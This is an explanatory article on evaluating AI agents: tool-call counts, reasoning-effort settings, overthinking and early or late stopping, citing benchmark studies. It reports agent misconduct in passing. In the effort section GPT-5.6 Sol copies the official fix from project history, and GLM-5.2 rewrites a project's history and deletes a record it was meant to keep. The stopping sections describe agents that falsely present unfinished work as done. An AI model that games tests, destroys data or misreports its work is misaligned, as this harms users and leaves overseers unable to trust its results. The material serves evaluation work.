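Sharing a model predicted agreement better than sharing a harness. Differences in solve rate explain part of this. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of the tasks and Claude 3 Opus 15.1%, so the two could not have agreed on more than 48.5% of them. But solve rates also varied more with the model than with the harness. Changing the model within SWE-agent moved the solve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solve rate by 19.4 points and Claude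 4 Sonnet's by only 3.8.

Some of a model's behavior also stayed similar across agent frameworks. Claude 4 Sonnet made 18.2 validation actions per run in SWE-agent and 20.0 in OpenHands, even though SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long and OpenHands's are 5,602. But it wrote more bug-reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands.

Counts from different harnesses still can't be compared safely. The model may largely determine which tasks an agent solves, but the tools change how many turns it takes, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

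### Counts on newer models

Research from autumn 2026 allows the counts to be tested on newer agents and on work other than coding. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations. In each one, a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-ups, and the model can ask the user questions and call tools that look up information. A model "gives up" when it ends its work on a request with a call that marks the request as abandoned.

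| Model | Requests fulfilled | Final calls that give up | Tool calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 0.1% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 0.6% | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 1.1% | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 1.6% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.0% | 6.1% | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.9% | 7.9% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 7.1% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 6.9% | 3.6 |
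| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 12.4% | 10.7 |

Gholami and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.93 between giving up and success. The same calculation for the number of tool calls gives about −0.03. For example, of the two best models, GLM-5.2 made more than twice as many calls as Opus 4.8 but fulfilled slightly fewer requests. These results don't suggest that the number of calls helps predict success, though with only nine models, a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

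Giving up correlates with failure partly by definition, because a model that abandons a request has usually failed. But giving up is too rare to explain most failures. Opus 4.8 failed at 30.4% of requests and almost never gave up.

A low call count can partly reflect work the agent never attempted. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 3.6 calls per conversation, and a language model that graded the conversations gave it the highest mark for efficiency. But it answered 28.3% of the opening requests without calling any tool, and fulfilled only 44.3% of those, compared with about 63% of the opening requests for which it did call a tool. The two groups of requests may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that more calls would have helped.

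In coding, the newer results partly contradict the older ones. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 171 tasks that require matching changes to at least two software projects. All five ran in mini-swe-agent with high reasoning effort and a limit of 300 steps.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 152.7 |
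| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 45.0% | 182.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.9% | 141.7 |

The best model took about a fifth as many steps as the second best. The models' step counts differed much more than the sizes of their final changes, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did more in each step. Chen and colleagues read the trajectories and found that these two models tended to start editing earlier and make larger edits. DeepSeek and GLM explored for longer and then alternated between small edits and tests.

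This is evidence against the idea that runs with a later first edit succeed more often. But Chen and colleagues give no figures for the timing, and "early" is hard to interpret when runs differ so much in length. An edit at step 9 is more than a quarter of the way through a 33-step run but only 6% of the way through a 153-step run. A model that reads several files in one command may also have read as much by step 5 as another has by step 20.

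Chen and colleagues also changed the tasks while keeping the models and harness the same. They made 330 easier tasks from the 165 that involve exactly two projects. Each easier task requires a change to only one project, with both still available to read. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.6% of these in an average of 18.5 steps, and DeepSeek solved 61.8% in 126.9. Both models took more steps and failed more often on the original two-project tasks, as the confounding explanation predicts. DeepSeek took nearly seven times as many steps as GPT on the easier tasks, but less than five times as many on the harder ones. The ratio between two models' step counts therefore also depends on the tasks.

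### What the extra calls were for

Two agents can also reach the same score with very different amounts of activity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, simulated personal assistants that look after someone's affairs for 60 days. The assistant has to notice problems, such as a bill that the bank shows as paid and the insurer as unpaid, and deal with them before a deadline. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 208 of 576 problems and Qwen3.8-Max resolved 206, but Qwen made 12,553 tool calls to Fable's 8,049. Grouping the calls by purpose shows where the difference lies:

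| Purpose of the call | Fable | Qwen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and comparing records, looking up procedures | 3,028 | 5,043 | +2,015 |
| Reporting risks and registering things to watch | 999 | 2,966 | +1,967 |
| Saving notes | 1,603 | 1,741 | +138 |
| Contacting people, requesting confirmation, intervening | 980 | 1,444 | +464 |
| Ending the day | 1,439 | 1,359 | −80 |
| Total | 8,049 | 12,553 | +4,504 |

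About 44% of Qwen's extra calls reported a risk or registered something to watch. These calls can keep a problem from being forgotten, but they don't resolve it. In one run, the simulated office rejected Qwen's request for a rent review because the evidence did not match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry when it arrived. Nobody had asked for that record, and Qwen was still waiting for it five days later.

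Qwen also made more attempts to contact people and intervene, so it did more than observe. The counts include attempts the simulation rejected, and some of the extra calls may therefore be failed tries at the same action.

Despite their equal scores, the two assistants resolved partly different problems. Both resolved the same 132 problems, but Fable alone resolved another 76 and Qwen alone another 74. Fable made fewer calls in all 24 pairs of matching runs, but it resolved more problems than Qwen in nine pairs, fewer in ten and the same number in five. Fable used fewer calls for the same overall result, whatever each call cost, but the lower count did not help predict which assistant would do better in a given run.

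An average can mislead in the other direction when some runs contain no calls at all. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026), in *EmailBench*, ran eight model configurations once each on 206 office tasks, such as sorting e-mails into folders or arranging a meeting. Four of them illustrate the problem. The last column follows from the others and leaves out the failures without calls:

| Model, as labelled | Failures without any call | Calls per success | Calls per failure | Calls per failure with at least one call |
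|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 137 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| o3 | 24 of 160 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71 of 159 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71 of 163 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

GPT-5 averaged 1.5 calls in failed runs and 3.0 in successful ones, but most of that difference comes from failed runs with no calls. Without them, the average for failed runs is 2.7. GPT-5 seems to have failed in two ways, by answering without touching the mailbox and by working on the task without completing it, so the average of 1.5 doesn't describe either kind of failure.

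Some tasks needed tools that the harness did not provide, so a model that replied without calls may have been right to say that it couldn't do them. But all eight configurations had the same tools, so missing tools can't fully explain why GPT-5 had 71 failures without calls and Sonnet had seven. Singh and colleagues could not confirm which public versions their model labels referred to, so the figures are best read as describing the eight configurations.

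Long failures need the same caution. In one run, an agent sorting an inbox made 29 calls, created the same three folders twice and hit the limit of 15 turns. The simulated mailbox did not consistently show the agent the effects of its changes, which may have caused some of the repetition. The successes and failures in the table also cover different tasks, so differences in difficulty could again affect the comparison.

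### A procedure for a fair comparison

A team that wants to compare two agents, or to find out whether long runs are a warning sign for one agent, can avoid most of these problems with a small experiment:

1. Give the agents the same tasks in the same harness, with the same tools, instructions, reasoning effort and limits. Use many tasks, because one can give the wrong impression. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), Kimi-K3.1-Pro used 29 calls on a wind and solar task and the related model K3 used 70. K3 had made 19 requests to zoom in on an image without specifying which part, and each one either failed or returned the whole image. On a task about a nutrition label, the order was reversed, with 76 calls for K3.1-Pro and 42 for K3.

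2. Run each agent at least three times on every task. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on the logic of computer games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 45.4% of the tasks in an average attempt. It solved 62.5% at least once in three attempts but only 27.8% all three times. A single run would have put many of those tasks firmly in the wrong group.

3. To compare successes with failures, subtract within each agent and task first, and average the differences afterwards. In the invented example, the differences are +4 and +6 turns, so successes are five turns longer on average, whereas pooling made them look 18.4 turns shorter. Only tasks with both outcomes can contribute. These made up 22.5% of the combinations in Lee's data, so it is worth stating how many there were and remembering that the result may not hold for tasks the agent always solves or always fails.

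4. Report turns and tool calls separately, and divide the calls by type. *RideWay* (2026), a test of agents that book rides, includes successful runs with too many of one and hardly any excess of the other. One agent guessed at five places before it used the destination that the user had given, which wasted calls. Another asked for the same address three times after the user had told it to handle the booking, which wasted turns. Where the agent can write scripts, count the operations inside each one as well.

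5. Separate failures without any calls, failures that hit a limit and failures that the agent ended itself. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which uses scientific software, a Qwen model ran out of its allowance in 37.3% of attempts and spent 48.5 minutes on an average failure. Claude Haiku never ran out and spent 7.7 minutes. Medians are useful here too, because a few very long runs can dominate an average.

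6. If the team wants to know whether a habit causes success, change that habit and nothing else. For example, it could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without an instruction to read the relevant files before editing. The logs should confirm that the instruction really delayed the first edit, and the solve rates can then show whether the delay helped.

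## Judging the balance between thinking and acting

At each turn, an agent can think further, gather information or change something. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes the first part of this choice formally. Let *x* stand for everything in the prompt so far and π for the model. The model either writes some reasoning *r* and then picks an action *a* in the light of both, or picks the action straight away:

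*r* ~ π(· | *x*), then *a* ~ π(· | *x*, *r*)  or  *a* ~ π(· | *x*)

In both cases, the model starts from the same *x*. Reasoning can help it make better use of what it knows, but to find out whether the customer with the broken kettle paid by card or with store credit, it has to call a tool or ask the customer.

The strongest argument for using tools early is that a single call can correct a wrong assumption, while an agent that keeps thinking may build on it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three ways thinking first led an agent to fail. In one, the agent did a calculation by reasoning alone, got it wrong and never ran the code that would have given the answer. In another, it searched for confirmation of a strong hunch instead of searching for the answer. In the third, it concluded that it couldn't access an online document and gave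 up without searching.

The argument for deliberation is that feedback comes only after the action, when it may be too late. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Early errors also use up later turns. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a run in which an agent left out a closing bracket in a tool call, then failed to correct it in 19 more attempts and reached the 20-turn limit.

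These arguments mostly concern different kinds of action. Looking up an order is quick and harmless, so the agent has little reason to think about it for long. A refund is hard to reverse, so it deserves more thought, and that thought is more useful after the agent has opened the order. Gupta and colleagues make a similar recommendation for coding agents, which is to reason just enough to choose the next action and to prefer gathering evidence over reasoning further.

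### Overthinking in early 2025

The best-known study of too much thinking dates from February 2025. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, defined overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They looked for three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
- **Rogue actions:** after a setback, it sends several actions that depend on one another without waiting for any results.
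- **Premature disengagement:** it stops because it has predicted the outcome, without checking.

They ran 19 models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each trajectory and scored it for overthinking from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the repair had passed the tests. Four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The results cover 3,908 trajectories, although the abstract gives 4,018.

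Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought, had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. The solve rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of score among reasoning models, and 16 percentage points lower among the others. But smaller models also tended to have higher scores, and small models solve fewer tasks for many reasons, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether overthinking causes failure.

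Comparing runs of the same model is more informative. o1 solved 21.0% of the tasks for $400 at low reasoning effort and 29.1% for $1,400 at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues then ran o1 more than once on each task at low effort and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scored of two runs at low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
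| Best-scored of three runs at low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One run at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Choosing between the low-effort runs at random would have left the solve rate at about 21%, so the score helped identify the successful runs. Differences between tasks can't explain this, because the runs being compared attempted the same task. Still, an agent that is confused by the code may both plan more and fail, so the result doesn't prove that planning caused the failures. The costs also seem to leave out the judge, since two runs at $400 each already come to $800.

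Despite its name, the overthinking score is better read as a measure of how far an agent ignores feedback than of how much it thinks. An agent can send rogue actions or stop too soon after very little thought, and o1 scored slightly lower when it thought more, averaging 2.43 with high effort and 2.77 with low. The paper's text gives the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages put the difference at about 14%.

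When the researchers let o1 use its built-in format for tool calls, its solve rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. They doubt that the format explains the whole gain, because a separate benchmark of tool use showed a much smaller gain, from 36% to 41%.

Newer models can think more without acting less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared runs on SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting. Runs averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at "xhigh", the highest setting tested. More effort meant more thinking and more turns. Some newer models also think between tool calls and keep that reasoning for later turns, so they can revise a plan when a result contradicts it.

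### Acting before looking

Roig documented the opposite failure in December 2025, after reading 900 trajectories by hand. They came from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all with thinking switched off. The benchmark ran each model about 240 times on each of ten office tasks, such as creating folders, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Roig read 30 random attempts per model and task.

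One task was to find a figure in a database whose table names the agent had not been given. Granite first guessed a table called "orders", got an error because the real name was "enterprise_orders", and then listed the tables. It next guessed the column names, got another error, and finally opened the schema, which lists every table and column. Runs like this could succeed, and the guesses added only a few turns. In other runs, Granite kept guessing column names or dropped the condition it couldn't work out. It succeeded in 13 of the 30 sampled attempts.

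Error messages can help an agent correct a wrong guess only if the guess causes an error. In a harder version of the task, Granite sometimes guessed the code for a region, such as "SW". When the database used a different code, the query ran normally and returned zero, and Granite accepted zero as the answer. DeepSeek avoided this on the first task by looking up the region codes in 27 of its 30 sampled attempts, and it succeeded in all 30. But on a task with four spreadsheets, it failed in 10 of 30 attempts. Each time it failed, it had read only the first few lines of each file and misjudged what values the rest contained.

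Roig's benchmark also included versions of the database tasks with an instruction to start with the schema. This makes them a test of the habit itself:

| Model and task | Success without the instruction | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small, one question | 13 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, six questions | 52.9% | 87.5% |

The first row is good evidence that looking first caused the improvement, because the instruction was the main difference between the versions. The second row is less clear, because its instruction also told DeepSeek to answer zero if a company was missing. Without that advice, DeepSeek sometimes used the figures of a company with a similar name.

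The models had thinking switched off in both versions, so the remedy was a different first action, not more thought. Current models may guess less often, but the instruction takes almost no effort to try.

### What happens when effort goes up

Reasoning effort is a setting, so it is easier to change than most agent habits. Kapoor and colleagues made 36 comparisons that changed only the effort and kept the benchmark, harness and model the same. They compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and o4-mini at low and high effort. With higher effort, accuracy rose in 15 comparisons and stayed the same or fell in the other 21. The abstract's phrase "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates this result, because the 21 include ties.

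The paper's main text does not explain the result beyond saying that the effect was inconsistent across benchmarks. One possible reason is that the "high" setting was still low for a long task. For the Claude models, it allowed 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in autumn 2026 with eight newer models. The table shows their results on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, after they removed the project history that contains the official fixes. "Top" is the highest setting they tested for each model. GLM-5.2 has no low setting.

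| Model | Terminal-Bench: low | High | Top | SWE-bench Pro: low | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 71.9% | 71.9% | – | 54.5% | 43.2% |
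| Inkling | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% | 54.5% | 61.4% | 72.7% |

More effort usually helped. Of the seven models with a low setting, six solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at the top setting than at the low one, and five solved more on SWE-bench Pro. But the top setting was not always the best, and the differences between the high and top settings were often small. Each model attempted each task once per setting, so on SWE-bench Pro one task changes a model's score by 2.3 percentage points.

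An agent can also score higher on average while failing tasks it solved before. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight. In a separate set of runs with four attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between the same two settings. Sun and colleagues note that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, so they are not evidence that more thinking makes a particular task harder.

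Some of the apparent benefit of higher reasoning effort came from finding the official fix. When the original project history was available, GPT-5.6 Sol opened that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its solve rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. Without the history, and with internet access restricted, it solved 59.1% at both settings. In one run with the history, it wrote its own fix, then found the official one, overwrote its work with it and confirmed that the two files matched. The same model had solved that task on its own with reasoning switched off, at about a fifth of the cost.

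Higher effort also led Claude Sonnet 5 to check its work more, even on Terminal-Bench tasks where the outcome didn't change. The average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest effort to 12.3 at the highest on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

More checking doesn't necessarily prevent serious mistakes either. In one task, agents had to remove secret information from a project. GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

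Turning reasoning off did not reliably save time or money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

Extra thinking made a large difference in *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026). Agents received tools with meaningless names and had to learn what each one did by trying it. In one version, a quarter of the names changed between tasks. An agent completed an episode only if it solved all five tasks in a row.

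| Model | Names stay the same: low to high effort | Names change: low to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% to 100% | 10% to 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% to 100% | 60% to 100% |

When they failed at low effort, Gemini always stopped early, while Sonnet kept going until it reached the limit of 100 actions per task. When the names changed, Sonnet also used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652), partly because it repeated more of its searches.

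Even at high effort, neither model found the efficient way to recover. The changed names formed a loop of seven. If the agent called a name and a different tool responded, it could look up that tool's old name in its notes and call that name next. Following the loop would find the right tool with at most six extra calls, and would average 4.25 per task. At high effort, Sonnet used about 32. The extra thinking made its search less wasteful but didn't give it a better method. It took the next step in the loop 14.0% of the time at low effort and 14.1% at high effort, not far above the 10.6% expected from random choices.

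No single effort setting was best for every task. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to choose a setting from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. Starting at the lowest reasoning setting and retrying at the highest after a failed test worked better. On Terminal-Bench, this gave GPT-5.6 Sol a success rate of 88.6%, up from 83.0% when it always used the highest setting, and cost 17.4% less.

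Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. In the runs with four attempts per task, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8% with a low-effort attempt followed by an xhigh one, and 79.9% with two at xhigh, which cost about 60% more. The method also needs a reliable test and a fresh start for the second attempt, so it suits repairing code in a copy of the project but not issuing refunds, where the first attempt may already have paid the wrong customer.

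### When to plan and what to remember

Agents can also vary how often they make a new plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested this in a simulated task where an agent works with a partner. One version replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted the agent's expectations. In one setting, the timing of new plans mattered more than their number. This version replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, while replanning every ten steps produced 43 new plans and a reward of 1,490. Two other rules produced 119 and 169 new plans, with rewards of 1,480 and 1,510.

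A good time for an agent to replan is after it has explored its environment. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed substantially more of their tasks when they revised their plans after exploring a website, probably because the new plans reflected what the site allowed. This happened even though the revised plans were less like those written by people. For plans in ordinary language, exact matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.

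Thinking between calls seems to help most when the agent can refer back to it. An agent that has already ruled out a cause, for example, doesn't have to work that out again. In *DeepTool* (2026), a model that kept its reasoning from earlier turns did better on all seven benchmarks than one that kept only the tool results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also reports gains from keeping the reasoning, especially on long research and coding tasks.

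Whether this is worthwhile depends on its cost. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested removing a tool that an agent used as a scratchpad while solving visual puzzles. The agent's success rate fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, but its costs fell by 32%, so each solved puzzle cost about 24% less. An operator who needs as many correct answers as possible would keep the scratchpad, but one with a tight budget might not.

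Thinking before every action can also hurt an agent's performance. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 controlled agents in simulated physical environments. Thinking before each action improved their planning but made them worse at precise movements, such as lining up with an object.

### A test at three effort settings

Published results can't show which setting suits a particular shop or office, but a small experiment can. Suppose the shop with the refund agent collects 40 past requests, including some difficult ones, and runs each three times at low, medium and high effort. Everything else stays the same, and the agent works on a copy of the shop's systems so that no money moves. The shop records three results for each run:

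- **Success:** the final records are correct, whatever the agent's message says.
- **Ungrounded action:** the agent changed something on the basis of a fact that it had neither looked up nor received from the customer. A program can flag refunds whose order number or amount doesn't appear earlier in the log. A person should check the flagged runs, because the agent may have calculated a partial refund correctly.
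- **Irreversible error:** the agent made a wrong change that the shop couldn't fully take back in real life, such as a payment to the wrong person or an e-mail with someone else's address. The shop should list these actions before the test.

Evaluations should count irreversible errors separately because a success rate doesn't distinguish them from other failures. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details.

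The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Effort | Successful runs | Runs with an ungrounded action | Runs with an irreversible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 of 120 | 15 | 4 |
| Medium | 106 of 120 | 5 | 0 |
| High | 108 of 120 | 5 | 0 |

These results favour medium effort. It produced fewer errors of both kinds than low effort, and the two extra successes at high effort could easily be chance. If low effort had matched medium on all three measures and cost less in practice, it would have been the better choice for the shop. High effort would be worth paying for if it clearly raised the success rate or prevented errors that remained at medium.

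If ungrounded actions are common at every effort setting, effort is probably not the problem. The shop could add an instruction to open the order and payment record before any refund, as in Roig's database tasks, and run the test again. If higher effort brings more successes but also more irreversible errors, the shop should stay with the lower setting or keep the agent from taking those actions alone, because a few more correct refunds may not make up for one large payment to a stranger.

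Even with zero errors in 120 runs, the error rate could be as high as about 2.5%, or one refund in 40. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of runs, with 95% confidence. The real limit is somewhat higher, because three runs of the same request are not fully independent. A shop that handles thousands of refunds would need a much larger test, made up mostly of requests where a mistake would be expensive.

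## Finding out why a run ended too early or too late

More reasoning effort is unlikely to help an agent that writes "I'll now issue the refund" and makes no tool call. In many harnesses, a message without a tool call is the stop signal, so the run ends there and the customer gets no money. Another agent may do everything the customer asked and then spend ten more turns rereading the refund policy. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to sort runs by how they ended:

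| | The agent stops | The agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Normal ending | Late stopping |
| Task not finished | Premature completion, giving up or an unintended pause | Ordinary work, or late stopping if further calls no longer help |

The row depends on the actual state of the orders, files or tests, and the column depends on the log.

When an agent stops with work remaining, its final message shows which kind of ending it was. In premature completion, the agent presents the task as done. An agent that gives up says it hasn't finished, as in the abandoned requests that Gholami and colleagues counted. Giving up can be right, for example if the refund tool is broken. In an unintended pause, the agent promises a next step or asks a question the user has already answered. It doesn't claim to have finished, but the harness may still record the run as complete.

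An exhausted budget belongs in the right-hand column, because the harness stops an agent that would otherwise have continued. A single response can also have a limit. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its current models, a response that reaches its limit ends with the stop reason "max_tokens". If a report breaks off with that stop reason, the operator should raise the limit or lower the effort setting, because telling the agent to finish the job won't help.

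### Formal conditions for stopping too early or too late

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define these mistakes precisely enough for software to look for them. Their system, AgentScope, turns a trajectory into a graph of steps and then asks a language model narrow questions about particular steps. It reports premature termination when this condition holds:

not goalMet(*last output*, endReq(*H*))

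*H* is the whole history of the run. The function endReq extracts what the final output must contain, and goalMet is a language model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the last output contains it.

Continuing too long is a "termination miss":

there is a final output *n* with later steps *P*, and continued(*n*, *P*)

Here, continued is a judgement that the agent kept reasoning or calling tools after it had given its final answer.

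Suppose the customer with the broken kettle wants a £40 refund and also wants to cancel a second kettle that hasn't shipped. In this invented example, the harness on the left ends the run at the first message without a tool call, while the one on the right waits for a "done" call:

| Turn | Premature termination | Termination miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the order and the payment record | Open the order and the payment record |
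| 2 | Refund £40 | Refund £40 and cancel the second kettle |
| 3 | Open the payment record again | Open the order and the payment record again |
| 4 | "I have refunded £40." | "I have refunded £40 and cancelled the second kettle." |
| 5 | – | Open the payment record a third time |
| 6 | – | Open the refund policy |
| 7 | – | Call the "done" tool |

The first run counts as premature termination because its last output contains nothing about the second kettle. The second run has a complete answer at turn 4, so turns 5 and 6 are a termination miss.

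The condition for premature termination has a serious gap because it checks the last output, not the order itself. If the first agent had falsely written that it cancelled the second kettle, goalMet could return "yes". The condition also covers runs that aren't premature completions, such as those where the agent honestly gives up or the harness cuts it off, because these don't meet the goal either. It therefore works better as a first filter, before someone reads the final message and checks the records.

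The condition for a termination miss is too narrow for many harnesses. If the harness ends the run at the first message without a tool call, nothing can follow that message. The agent can still waste 20 turns repeating tests before it writes that message, and the formula would not detect them. In such a harness, the count should start at the last change that the task required.

Bi and colleagues have a separate condition, called a "step loop", for when a group of steps repeats the group just before it without observable progress. For example, an agent might search for an order by e-mail address and open it, then search by surname and open the same order. The two searches have different inputs, so a program that counts identical calls would miss the repetition.

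Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 failed runs. They made these by inserting failures of ten types, including early endings and loops, into successful runs, so the cause of each failure was known. With GPT-5.1 as the judge and no access to the correct solution, AgentScope found the exact faulty step in 31.35% of the runs, and its list of possible failure types included the right one in 45.87%. When the same model judged each whole trajectory at once, it found the step in only 3.63% of runs and the type in 18.15%.

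AgentScope's advantage largely disappeared on failures that the researchers had not inserted. On 126 runs from an existing collection, it found the faulty step in 25.40% of cases, the same as a simpler method that went through the run step by step. Part of the difficulty is that a run can go wrong in several places. People had usually labelled the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one that best explains the outcome. An early stop may result from an earlier mistake. For example, if an agent opens the wrong customer's order, finds no kettle and gives up, telling it to persist would not correct the mistake.

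### Running out of room, or appearing to

An agent can end a run early because it underestimates how much of its context window remains. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, September 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks its remaining context and took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to be near the limit, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates were precise but consistently too low. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, calls this behavior "context anxiety".

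An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop this, so Cognition repeated it at the end. Cognition also turned on a context window of one million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. This is useful evidence about the cause, because the model appeared to have more room even though the cap still limited the space the agent could use. But Cognition doesn't report how many runs ended early with and without the larger window, and its reported gain of 12% on its own tests is for the rebuilt Devin as a whole.

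You can spot this pattern in a log if the harness records how full the context window is at each turn. The signs are a progress summary, a hurried fix and a final message while much of the window is still free. A burst of notes is weaker evidence, since Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes for itself anyway, though it did so more often near the context limit.

Anthropic saw the same early endings in Sonnet 4.5 and added context resets to its harness to prevent them. When it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behaviour was gone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". A workaround can become unnecessary when the model changes, so an operator who switches models should test whether each one still helps.

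Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model may suggest a new session, offer to hand over or trim its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. According to Anthropic, only the earlier Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 track their remaining context themselves. The countdown is easy to find in the log, and the first remedy is to remove it. If the harness must show it, Anthropic suggests telling the model that it has ample context left and should continue, which is sensible only if enough context does remain.

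Sometimes the agent does run out of room in its context window, and the harness summarizes the older messages. If the summary leaves out the second kettle, the agent may stop after the refund. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5's own notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. To find such an omission, someone has to compare the summary with the original request. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic provides an instruction for writing summaries that preserve the user's constraints exactly and list everything still open.

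### Announcing work instead of doing it

Deep into a long session, Fable 5 can also end a turn by describing its next step without making the tool call. Anthropic says this is rare and that replying "continue" is enough to restart the work. But if nobody is watching an overnight run, it may stay stopped until someone replies in the morning.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the next version making the same announcements on complex, unattended tasks, and asking permission to do what the user had already asked for. Neither guide says how often this happens, so it's unclear from them whether the newer model does it less.

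In the log, the last message says what the model will do next, but no tool call follows. A technical fault can produce a nearly identical ending. When developers turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its ordinary text. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the turn then completes normally and the call never runs. The written-out call also stays in the history and affects later turns. Telling the model to carry out the steps it announces doesn't fix this fault. Anthropic mainly recommends leaving thinking on and lowering the effort setting if cost matters.

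A model may also pause to ask the user a question. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to do this when the answer could change the result. The model may also pause because a file it has read, such as a project's standing instructions, contains unclear or conflicting guidance. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file and quote the instruction that made it pause. A person can then check the quotation against the file instead of relying on the model's account of why it stopped, which could be wrong.

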